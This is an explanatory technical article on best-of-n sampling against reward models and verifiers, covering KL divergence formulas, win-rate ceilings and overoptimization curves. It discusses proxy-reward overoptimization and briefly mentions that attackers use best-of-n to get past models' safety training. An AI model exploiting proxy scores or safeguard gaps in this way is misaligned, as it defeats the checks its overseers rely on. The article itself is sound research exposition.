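# Best-of-n sampling against reward models and verifiers

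## What best-of-n sampling is and what it selects for

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The score usually comes from either a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer or an automatic check, such as running code against tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also calls the method rejection sampling or reranking, and *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on self-taught reasoning models, calls it best-of-k. The method is old for the field, but *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) still describes it as widely used.

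### The procedure

In steps, the algorithm is as follows.

1. Fix a prompt, a model to sample from, and a scorer.
2. Draw n answers from the model independently, so that no answer depends on the others.
3. Score every answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

The unmodified model that generates the answers is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is a complete answer. When n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as ordinary sampling from the reference policy.

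The proxy reward is the score used for selection, and the true reward is the quality somebody actually wants. Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases, n is 4, and a careful astronomer could supply the true reward on the same scale as the proxy. The answers and scores in this example are invented.

| Draw | Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vague: the Moon looks different as it moves | 0.3 | 0.2 |
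| 2 | Plain: as the Moon orbits, we see more or less of its sunlit half | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Wrong: the Earth's shadow covers it | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 4 | Long: several tidy paragraphs with the right explanation, plus a false claim that the Earth's shadow makes the crescent | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Best-of-4 returns the long answer. Its true reward is 0.4, slightly above the four answers' average of 0.25, so selection did a little better than picking at random. The long answer is about 1.1 above average in proxy reward but only 0.15 above average in true reward. If the program had stopped after two draws, it would have returned the plain answer, which was better for the user.

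Only the order of the scores affects which answer is chosen. Doubling every score, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, leaves the choice unchanged. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study that used best-of-n sampling, lists this as one of the method's advantages. Raising the plain answer's score from 1.1 to 1.6 would not change the choice either.

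People use a proxy because the true reward takes a lot of work to measure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of factual accuracy, which a person has to check carefully. Even experiments often use a stand-in for the true reward, usually called the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label pairs of answers, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

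### Reward models

A reward model is a network that gives an answer a numerical score. Its training data are normally comparisons, since people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a new layer that outputs a single number r. A standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, then connects scores with choices:

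probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In the Moon example, the long answer scores 0.6 higher than the plain one, which predicts that about 65% of people would prefer it.

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice. This loss is about 0.44 if the labeller picks the long answer and about 1.04 if they pick the plain one, in which case the update raises the plain answer's score relative to the long one's.

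The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt therefore fits the data equally well, and a score of 1.7 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. This does not affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to set a fixed pass mark.

A reward model can have respectable overall agreement with human labellers and still make a particular kind of error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, nearly the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored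 it higher only 62.6% of the time. Best-of-n sampling selects the highest-scoring answer, so it will tend to pick answers that benefit from such errors.

### Verifiers

In the strict sense, a verifier is a check that accepts or rejects an answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which judges each candidate on its own against a criterion of correctness. Its examples of verifiers include proof checkers, unit tests (small programs that run code and compare the result with the expected one) and language models acting as judges. A proof that passes a proof checker is correct, but code that passes its unit tests may still contain a bug that the tests miss. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and false positives limit accuracy no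 matter how many samples are drawn.

In best-of-n sampling, a verifier acts as a scorer that gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to rejected ones. All accepted answers tie for first place, so the program can stop at the first one that passes, which makes n the maximum number of attempts. If none passes, the program can report failure. Ranking by a reward model gives no basis for reporting failure, because some answer always comes first, even when all of them are bad.

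In practice, the distinction between verifiers and reward models is not sharp, and the terms overlap. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a network on those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. They called the network a verifier, but they used it to rank 100 new solutions and return the top one. *V-STaR* gives "outcome-supervised reward model" as another name for this kind of network. It is trained on correctness, like a verifier, and outputs a graded score, like a reward model.

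A threshold turns any such score into an accept-or-reject check. Suppose a program returns the first Moon answer with a proxy reward above 1.0. It returns the plain answer, which came up before the long one. With the threshold at 1.5, only the long answer passes. A threshold ignores the ordering among the answers above it, which happened to help when the threshold was 1.0. So whether a network counts as a reward model or a verifier depends partly on how the surrounding program uses its score.

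### Origins and uses

One of the first uses of best-of-n with language models was to test automatic measures of summary quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) mainly used reinforcement learning to train models to summarize Reddit posts, but it also tested which measures could withstand optimization. The researchers used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to select summaries by ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, and by three reward models. People judged the summaries selected by ROUGE to be significantly worse than those selected by the reward models. The paper calls best-of-n an inefficient optimization technique but recommends it for its simplicity. Cobbe and colleagues cite another early case, a sample-and-rank method for collaborative storytelling, also from 2020.

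A year later Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, made selection part of the finished system. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write referenced answers to questions from Reddit. For each question they drew 4, 16 or 64 answers, with more for larger models, and kept the one that a reward model trained on about 16,000 human comparisons scored highest. For the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time, and to answers written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time. On school mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues found that ranking solutions improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

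The most direct application of best-of-n sampling is still reranking answers at inference, when the model is in use. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that can use a frontier model only through a restricted interface. A car manufacturer, for instance, might want to adapt a third-party in-car assistant to its customers' feedback. It cannot change the model's weights, but it can ask for several answers and choose among them.

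Developers also use selection to produce training data. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 2, whose developers fine-tuned the base model on outputs picked by best-of-n. Developers of reasoning models can train on only the solutions that pass a verifier. To solve a coding or mathematics problem, a program keeps sampling until a solution passes the tests or the proof checker. Attackers also use best-of-n to get past a model's safety training, which the same paper lists among the method's applications.

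### Where the optimization happens

Best-of-n sampling is a simple form of optimization in which each option in a set has a score and a program takes the option with the highest one. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, reserves the word "selection" for processes that choose among explicitly given options. It contrasts these with "control" processes, such as a heat-seeking missile that steers while it flies. The essay's most basic example of selection is a filter, and best-of-n is a process of this kind. A filter has limited power because it runs only once, whereas natural selection runs repeatedly on its own results.

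Best-of-n sampling maximizes the score only in its last step, outside the model. The reference policy never receives the scores, and its weights and the probability of each individual draw are the same at n = 64 as at n = 1. If an engineer replaces the reward model with one that gives high scores to short answers, the system's output becomes shorter at once, with no retraining. A high-scoring answer is therefore no evidence that the sampled model represents or pursues the reward. In reinforcement learning, where the reward shapes the weights, researchers dispute how far the trained model comes to aim at reward. The selection step in best-of-n raises no such question, because the maximization is explicit in the code.

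The selection step does not change the model's weights. However, the reference policy may already have been trained against the reward model, as when Nakano and colleagues also tried sampling from a model they had trained by reinforcement learning. If developers later fine-tune a model on the selected answers, the selection does affect that model's weights.

### One setting, and a way to measure its effect

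Once an engineer has chosen the reference policy and the scorer, n is the only setting left. Increasing it takes more compute. Generating 64 answers takes roughly 64 times as much compute as generating one, and each answer must also be scored, though the work can run in parallel. Nakano and colleagues note that the method needs no additional training but uses more compute at inference.

Increasing n also strengthens the optimization. A single draw from the reference policy has a 1% chance of being among the 1% of answers with the highest proxy reward. The best of n draws is in that group with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 4% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16 and 47% for n = 64. Under the plain rule, drawing more samples always means relying more heavily on the proxy, and past some n the true reward may fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

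To compare strengths of optimization, researchers measure how far the selected answers have moved from the reference policy, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each answer has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the answers that selection returns. It is measured in nats, and a value of zero means that selection has changed nothing.

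Beirami and colleagues use a case small enough to work by hand. A model gives one of two answers, each half the time, and the scorer rates one of them higher. With n = 2, the program returns the lower-rated answer only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher-rated answer has thus gone from 1/2 to 3/4, and the lower-rated one from 1/2 to 1/4:

KL divergence = 3/4 × ln(3/4 ÷ 1/2) + 1/4 × ln(1/4 ÷ 1/2) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 ≈ 0.13 nats

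With n = 4, the lower-rated answer is returned one time in sixteen, and the divergence is about 0.46 nats. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which it reaches when the program always returns the higher-rated answer. A language model has far more than two possible answers, so its divergence can be much larger.

Beirami and colleagues want a small KL divergence because it implies that selection has largely preserved the reference policy's capabilities. OpenAI treats the divergence as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. It does not measure improvement. If the scorer in the two-answer example had its ratings backwards, best-of-2 would return the worse answer three times out of four, and the divergence would still be 0.13 nats.

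## Calculating how far selection shifts a model's outputs

When a model has only two possible answers, it is easy to list them and average their log ratios. A language model has far too many possible answers for that. For best-of-n sampling, though, the average has a short formula:

KL divergence = ln n − (n−1)/n

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used this formula in 2020, and Gao and colleagues used it to calculate their KL values for best-of-n. The formula depends only on n, so an engineer can compute the divergence before drawing any answers, but it is exact only when draws never repeat and never tie on score. Otherwise the true divergence is lower, sometimes much lower.

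### Deriving the formula

We assume for now that no answers repeat or tie in score. Each answer has a quantile u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. An answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them.

1. The quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout.
2. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n.
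3. Differentiating u^n gives the density of the selected answer's quantile, n·u^(n−1). The density before selection was 1, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u.
4. The log ratio of that answer is therefore ln n + (n−1) ln u.
5. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over selected answers, which requires the average of ln u. That is the integral of n·u^(n−1)·ln u from 0 to 1. The antiderivative is u^n ln u − u^n/n, and the integral comes to −1/n.
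6. Substituting gives ln n + (n−1) × (−1/n), which is ln n − (n−1)/n.

With n = 4, an answer at quantile u = 0.9 becomes 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes half as likely. The factor reaches its maximum, n, only at u = 1. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives an example in which the model outputs a number y uniformly between 0 and 1, and larger numbers earn more reward. Each number is then its own quantile, so the selected number has density n·y^(n−1).

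| n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

OpenAI's rough mnemonic for this result is that best-of-n is something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. Sampling only from the top 1/n would give a divergence of exactly ln n. Best-of-n sometimes returns an answer from below that group, so its divergence is lower by (n−1)/n, or nearly 1 nat when n is large. Doubling a large n adds only about 0.69 nats, and going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds about 4. OpenAI considers this slow growth the method's main limitation.

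The derivation uses only the ranks of the answers, so the divergence doesn't depend on how good the reward model is. At n = 64, an excellent reward model and a useless one both produce a divergence of 3.17 nats, provided that each gives every answer a fixed score that no other answer shares. A scorer that gave every draw a fresh random number would break this condition. It would select a draw at random, and the divergence would be zero.

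### Why the formula is an upper bound

OpenAI stated the formula only for distributions in which no single answer has positive probability. Language models do give some answers positive probability, so draws can repeat. Many later papers still applied the formula to language models as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound for a model with finitely many answers.

Their starting point is the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than this answer, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns the answer when all n draws score no higher and at least one of them is the answer itself:

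probability after selection = F^n − (F⁻)^n

In the example with two equally likely answers, the better answer has F = 1 and F⁻ = 1/2, so best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, or about 0.999 at n = 10. The exact KL divergence at n = 10 is about 0.685 nats, just under the example's limit of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The formula gives 1.40 nats, and its value keeps growing with n.

The better answer occupies the quantiles from 0.5 to 1. The derivation treats every point in that range as a different answer, so it includes a shift from the lower points to the higher ones. All these points are the same answer, so that shift does not change the output distribution. The formula's excess is the sum of such shifts over all answers.

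In general, the true divergence levels off at ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of giving the top-scoring answer. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the limit is about 6.9 nats, and the divergence flattens when n is near 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues also state that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.008 nats at n = 64. The formula can also be accurate when this condition isn't met. With 1,000 equally likely answers and n = 100, n² times the largest probability is 10, but the formula is off by less than 0.001 nats. In practice, the formula usually works well when n times the largest probability is small.

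In a more detailed version of their bound, the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the chance that two independent draws coincide. A batch of n draws contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the error is at most four times the average number of matching pairs per batch, which an engineer can measure. If one batch in a hundred contains a matching pair, the formula is at most about 0.04 nats too high. Pairs of different answers with equal scores should count as matches too, because selection depends only on the scores. Frequent matches are a reason to stop relying on the formula, though they don't prove that it is badly wrong.

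Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the upper bound holds even when the set of possible answers is infinite or some answers have the same score. The formula can therefore overstate the shift but not understate it, so published curves that plot reward against the formula don't make best-of-n look better than it is.

### Estimating the divergence when answers repeat

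Computing the exact divergence would take the probability and rank of every possible answer. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only one number besides n: ε, the probability that the reference policy gives the answer that best-of-n returned. An engineer can find it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. The estimate is the sum of two terms:

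(1−ε)^n × [ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n]

[1 − (1−ε)^n] × ln([1 − (1−ε)^n] / ε)

The estimator treats the returned answer as the highest-scoring of all possible answers, so it occupies the top ε of the quantile scale. The first term applies the original derivation to the lower-scoring answers. The second term is the contribution of the returned answer, which appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1−ε)^n. The total is close to ln n − (n−1)/n when nε is tiny and close to ln(1/ε) when nε is large.

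If a model picks each of the four options in a multiple-choice question equally often, ε is 1/4 whichever option best-of-16 returns. The estimate is 1.34 nats, the exact value is 1.33, and the formula gives 1.84.

The estimate can vary a lot from run to run when a very good answer is also very rare. One of Beirami and colleagues' test cases has five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 10,000, a run that finds the rare answer gives an estimate of about 8.2 nats, and a run that misses it gives about 1.4. A single run is therefore not enough, but the average over many runs is 5.68, very close to the true divergence of 5.67. The formula gives 8.21. Every estimate lies between zero and the formula's value, so at n = 64 the standard deviation cannot exceed about 1.6 nats, and averaging 100 independent runs reduces it to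 0.16 or less. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

The estimator was also tested on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was far too high even at n of about 20, and the estimator was considerably more accurate. The pattern was similar whether answers were scored by likelihood or brevity.

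The estimator is therefore worth using for short answers, multiple-choice questions and sampling at low temperature. Temperature controls how varied the draws are, and lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely answers. At temperature zero every draw is the same, so the true divergence is zero for any n. The value of ε must come from the same temperature as the draws. The formula is usually accurate enough for long answers, because exact repeats are so unlikely. For example, a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about 10^−31, so drawing it twice is practically impossible.

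Verifiers need separate treatment even when the answers are long, because all accepted answers tie. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of the reference policy's answers, and the program returns an arbitrary draw if none passes. The program returns an accepted answer with probability q = 1 − (1−a)^n, and the divergence is

q ln(q/a) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−a))

With a = 20% and n = 16, the KL divergence is 1.44 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula. For this a, it can't exceed ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, however large n is.

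A program may instead sample without limit until an answer passes. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat and show that its divergence is exactly ln(1/a). If a is unknown, a run that takes M attempts gives an unbiased estimate of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero if the first attempt passes. For example, a run that succeeds on its fifth attempt gives 2.08 nats. With a = 20%, the average over many runs is 1.61 nats.

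### The win rate ceiling

The KL divergence measures the size of the shift. The win rate, the chance that people or a scorer prefer the selected answer to a single answer from the reference policy, has an even simpler formula. Draw n + 1 answers and set one aside at random as the rival. If there are no ties, each answer is equally likely to have the highest score, so the rival comes out on top with probability 1/(n+1). In all other cases the best of the remaining n beats it. The win rate is therefore

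n/(n+1)

The quantile density gives the same result. An answer at quantile u scores higher than a randomly drawn answer with probability u, and the average of u under the density n·u^(n−1) is n/(n+1).

Beirami and colleagues state n/(n+1) as an upper bound on the win rate because ties, which count as half a win, lower it. With two equally likely answers, best-of-2 has a win rate of 0.625, not 0.667. Even with unlimited samples, the win rate only approaches 0.75, because half of the competing answers are the same good answer and tie with it. The shortfall below n/(n+1) is at most (n−1)/2 times the probability of the most likely answer.

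This calculation uses the scorer's own preferences. If people judge the answers instead, the win rate still cannot exceed n/(n+1) as long as their preferences follow some consistent ranking, because the selected answer cannot beat a rival that ranks above all n draws. But the actual win rate may be far lower. Nakano and colleagues measured 68% for best-of-64, where the ceiling is 98.5%. Some of that gap comes from differences between the reward model's ranking and people's, and some from inconsistency among the people, which pushes any measured win rate towards 50%.

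### Why expected reward grows with the square root of KL

The win rate does not measure how much better the selected answers are. If the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, no method with a KL divergence of K from that policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof.

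1. For any quantity f that depends on the answer, the average of f after selection is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f before selection. To see why, multiply each answer's original probability by e^f and rescale so that the total is 1. The KL divergence of the selected answers from this new distribution cannot be negative, and writing it out gives the inequality.
2. Choose f = t × (reward − μ), for some positive number t. Under a Gaussian, the logarithm of the average of e^f is t²σ²/2. So t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
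3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t, so take the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

A shifted bell curve also illustrates the square root. Moving the whole curve up by d standard deviations produces a divergence of d²/2 nats, so doubling the gain quadruples the divergence. A policy that shifted the curve this way would reach the limit exactly. It would have to multiply each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, which a variant called soft best-of-n imitates. Ordinary best-of-n cannot multiply any probability by more than n, and it falls slightly short of the limit. The gains in this table are in standard deviations.

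| n | Win rate ceiling | Limit on reward gain, √(2K) | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 0.99998 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

Best-of-n achieves 91% to 95% of the possible gain throughout. The first 64 samples raise the reward by 2.34 standard deviations, and the next 936 add only 0.90.

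Real rewards are only roughly Gaussian. Mroueh shows that the same limit holds whenever the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to K. Because the limit depends on how the reference policy's rewards are spread, a better algorithm cannot exceed it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with much heavier tails the square-root limit fails, and a small divergence can accompany an extreme reward.

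Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, object that the square root is only an upper bound, which methods cannot always reach. They derive the exact maximum for any reward distribution. Suppose a developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of λ for each nat of KL divergence. The best possible policy then raises the average reward by λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences between the new policy and the reference policy in both directions. For Gaussian rewards this equals σ√(2K), so the square root is the true maximum. For other distributions the maximum can be lower, and a developer can estimate the maximum from reference answers and their scores without training anything. In tests on safety and summarization, they found that best-of-n came close to the maximum.

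The limit applies to both increases and decreases in any quantity with a suitable distribution, including the true reward. If the true reward is Gaussian, best-of-64 cannot change its average by more than 2.52 of its own standard deviations. The proof does not determine whether the average will rise or fall.

### What a small KL divergence does and does not guarantee

How well a small divergence protects the reference policy's capabilities depends on how the shift came about.

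Best-of-n guarantees a limit on how often it returns any given kind of answer, and this limit is stronger than anything the KL divergence implies. The returned answer is always one of n ordinary draws from the reference policy. If that policy produces some kind of harmful answer with probability 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 64 draws is of that kind is 6.2%. Best-of-64 therefore cannot return such answers more than 6.2% of the time, even if the reward model scores them highest. The limit holds for each prompt separately.

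Without that guarantee, a policy with a KL divergence of 3.17 nats could raise the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to about 56%, if all of the divergence came from making those answers more common. Gao and colleagues note that a small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL, whereas other changes increase KL without affecting the reward. This is one reason KL is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with other methods.

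At commonly used values of n, best-of-n can shift a model's outputs substantially by some measures. Mroueh also bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. The bound is 25 percentage points at n = 2, 47 at n = 4 and 92 at n = 64. At n = 64, the top 6.4% of the reference policy's answers by score make up 98.5% of the selected ones. The KL divergence alone gives a weaker bound on total variation. The standard inequality sets this bound at √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence, and from n = 20 onwards it exceeds the maximum possible distance of 100 percentage points.

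How selection affects a capability depends on how that capability relates to the score. If the score is unrelated to factual accuracy, the selected answers are exactly as accurate as unselected ones, however large n is. If confident mistakes get high scores, accuracy falls, even though the KL divergence is the same in both cases. The divergence also depends on wording that may not matter. Two solutions to an equation that phrase the same steps differently count as different answers, so the divergence between the texts can be several nats while the final results hardly change. The selected answers therefore have to be tested for each capability of interest.

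A KL limit also cannot make up for a reward model trained on too little data. In Aouad and colleagues' model, M human comparisons are available to train the proxy, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to each prompt. The gain in true reward cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), whatever the KL budget. With 10,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 1%, the logarithm is about 5.3 nats. Best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of that size at n of about 550, and increasing n further does not raise the limit on true reward.

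## Measuring when more samples stop helping

Finding out whether the true reward rises or falls at a given n requires measuring it, or a good stand-in for it, on a sample of prompts. The measurements can come from human judgements, an answer key, or a larger reward model.

### One pool of answers for every n

The obvious method is to run best-of-n many times at each n and average the true reward of the returned answers. At n = 1,000, each run needs 1,000 answers for one measurement, and those answers aren't reused for other values of n. Nakano and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer answers, and later experiments used it.

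1. Draw a pool of N answers to each prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest.
2. Score every answer with both the proxy and the true reward.
3. Sort the pool by proxy reward, from lowest to highest.
4. For each n, take a weighted average of the true rewards, giving the i-th lowest answer the weight C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).
5. Average the results over all prompts.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The weight is the chance that the i-th answer wins in a random subset of n answers from the pool. The i-th answer wins in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets, the ones whose other n−1 members all rank below it. The weighted average therefore equals the average result over all possible subsets, so there is no need to draw any of them. The estimator is unbiased because each subset is a set of n independent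 draws.

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The answer with the lowest proxy reward wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two and the highest wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The four invented answers about the Moon have true rewards of −1.0, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.4, listed from lowest to highest proxy reward. The best-of-2 estimate is (0.2 + 2 × 1.4 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.70.

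| n | Weights, lowest to highest | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.70 | 0.40 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks at n = 2 and then falls. This is overoptimization in miniature.

For large pools the binomial coefficients are too big to compute directly. The weights are easier to compute from the top answer down. The top answer has weight n/N, and multiplying the weight of the i-th answer by (i−n)/(i−1) gives the weight of the next one down. If several answers tie on proxy reward, each should get the average true reward of the tied group.

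The weights also show which answers are most worth labelling. With a pool of 1,000 and n = 100, the 44 highest-ranked answers carry more than 99% of the weight. If human labels are expensive and only large n matters, labelling those 44 is nearly as good as labelling the whole pool.

The estimates become noisier as n approaches N, the number of answers drawn per prompt, because at n = N only one answer per prompt counts. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and swept n up to 8,192, so the last point on their curves depends on only 128 answers. Drawing several times as many answers per prompt as the largest n avoids this. Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their answers, so their errors are correlated and a smooth curve can still be wrong.

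The highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck, which makes the fall after it look larger than it is. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore count a decline only if a 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the last point, widened to account for the choice of peak, excludes zero.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure the whole curve. Their reference policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. They used the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then ran best-of-n against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, shifted and scaled so that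 the reference policy's average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The curve then has a simple form:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

α is the initial slope, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces the gains. Both depend on the reward model. (Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, with ln d in place of the second d.) Dividing both sides by d gives a straight line, α − βd, so an engineer can estimate both coefficients by ordinary linear regression.

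Gao and colleagues chose this form by trial and error, using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the form predicted the gold reward well. Curves found by trial and error are rarely tested on advance predictions like this. However, the 60-fold increase in n raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2, about 30% further along the axis on which they fitted the curve.

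They had less success fitting the proxy reward. It grew almost linearly with d, but no formula they tried fitted it well, and their extrapolations were too low.

### Where the curve peaks

The form gives the peak directly. The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α / (2β)

The gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²). It falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

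For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Solving ln n − (n−1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400, where the gold reward is 1.25 standard deviations. The last column shows the effect of doubling β.

| n | d | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
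| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With β = 0.2, the curve is very flat near its peak. Best-of-64 already achieves 92% of the maximum gold reward, and going far past the peak to 60,000 samples lowers the reward by only 0.09 from that maximum. The exact location of such a flat peak is hard to measure, and it hardly matters except for the compute that extra samples use. The gold reward would not return to zero until n reached about 200 billion.

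With β = 0.4, the peak is at n = 12, because doubling β divides the KL divergence at the peak by four and n grows roughly exponentially with KL. By n = 1,400 the gain is gone. The n at which more samples stop helping therefore depends strongly on the quality of the reward model, so a value measured with one reward model is a poor guide to the value for another.

### What moved the curve

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while holding the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached a higher peak. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak for a reward model of a given size.

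More training comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and extra passes over the same data didn't help. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. The researchers were surprised that larger reward models didn't need much less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so they warned that it might be peculiar to their setup.

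They also suspected that held-out loss alone determines how robust a reward model is to optimization, regardless of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. Their results at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. If so, a developer can compare two reward models trained on the same kind of data by their held-out loss, without running the whole best-of-n experiment.

Policy size mattered less than expected. Gao and colleagues tested policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters with the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from selection. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

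### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

The gold reward model is only a model of what people want. Any error it shares with the proxies goes undetected, because selecting for that error raises both scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and that their setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and what the labellers intended.

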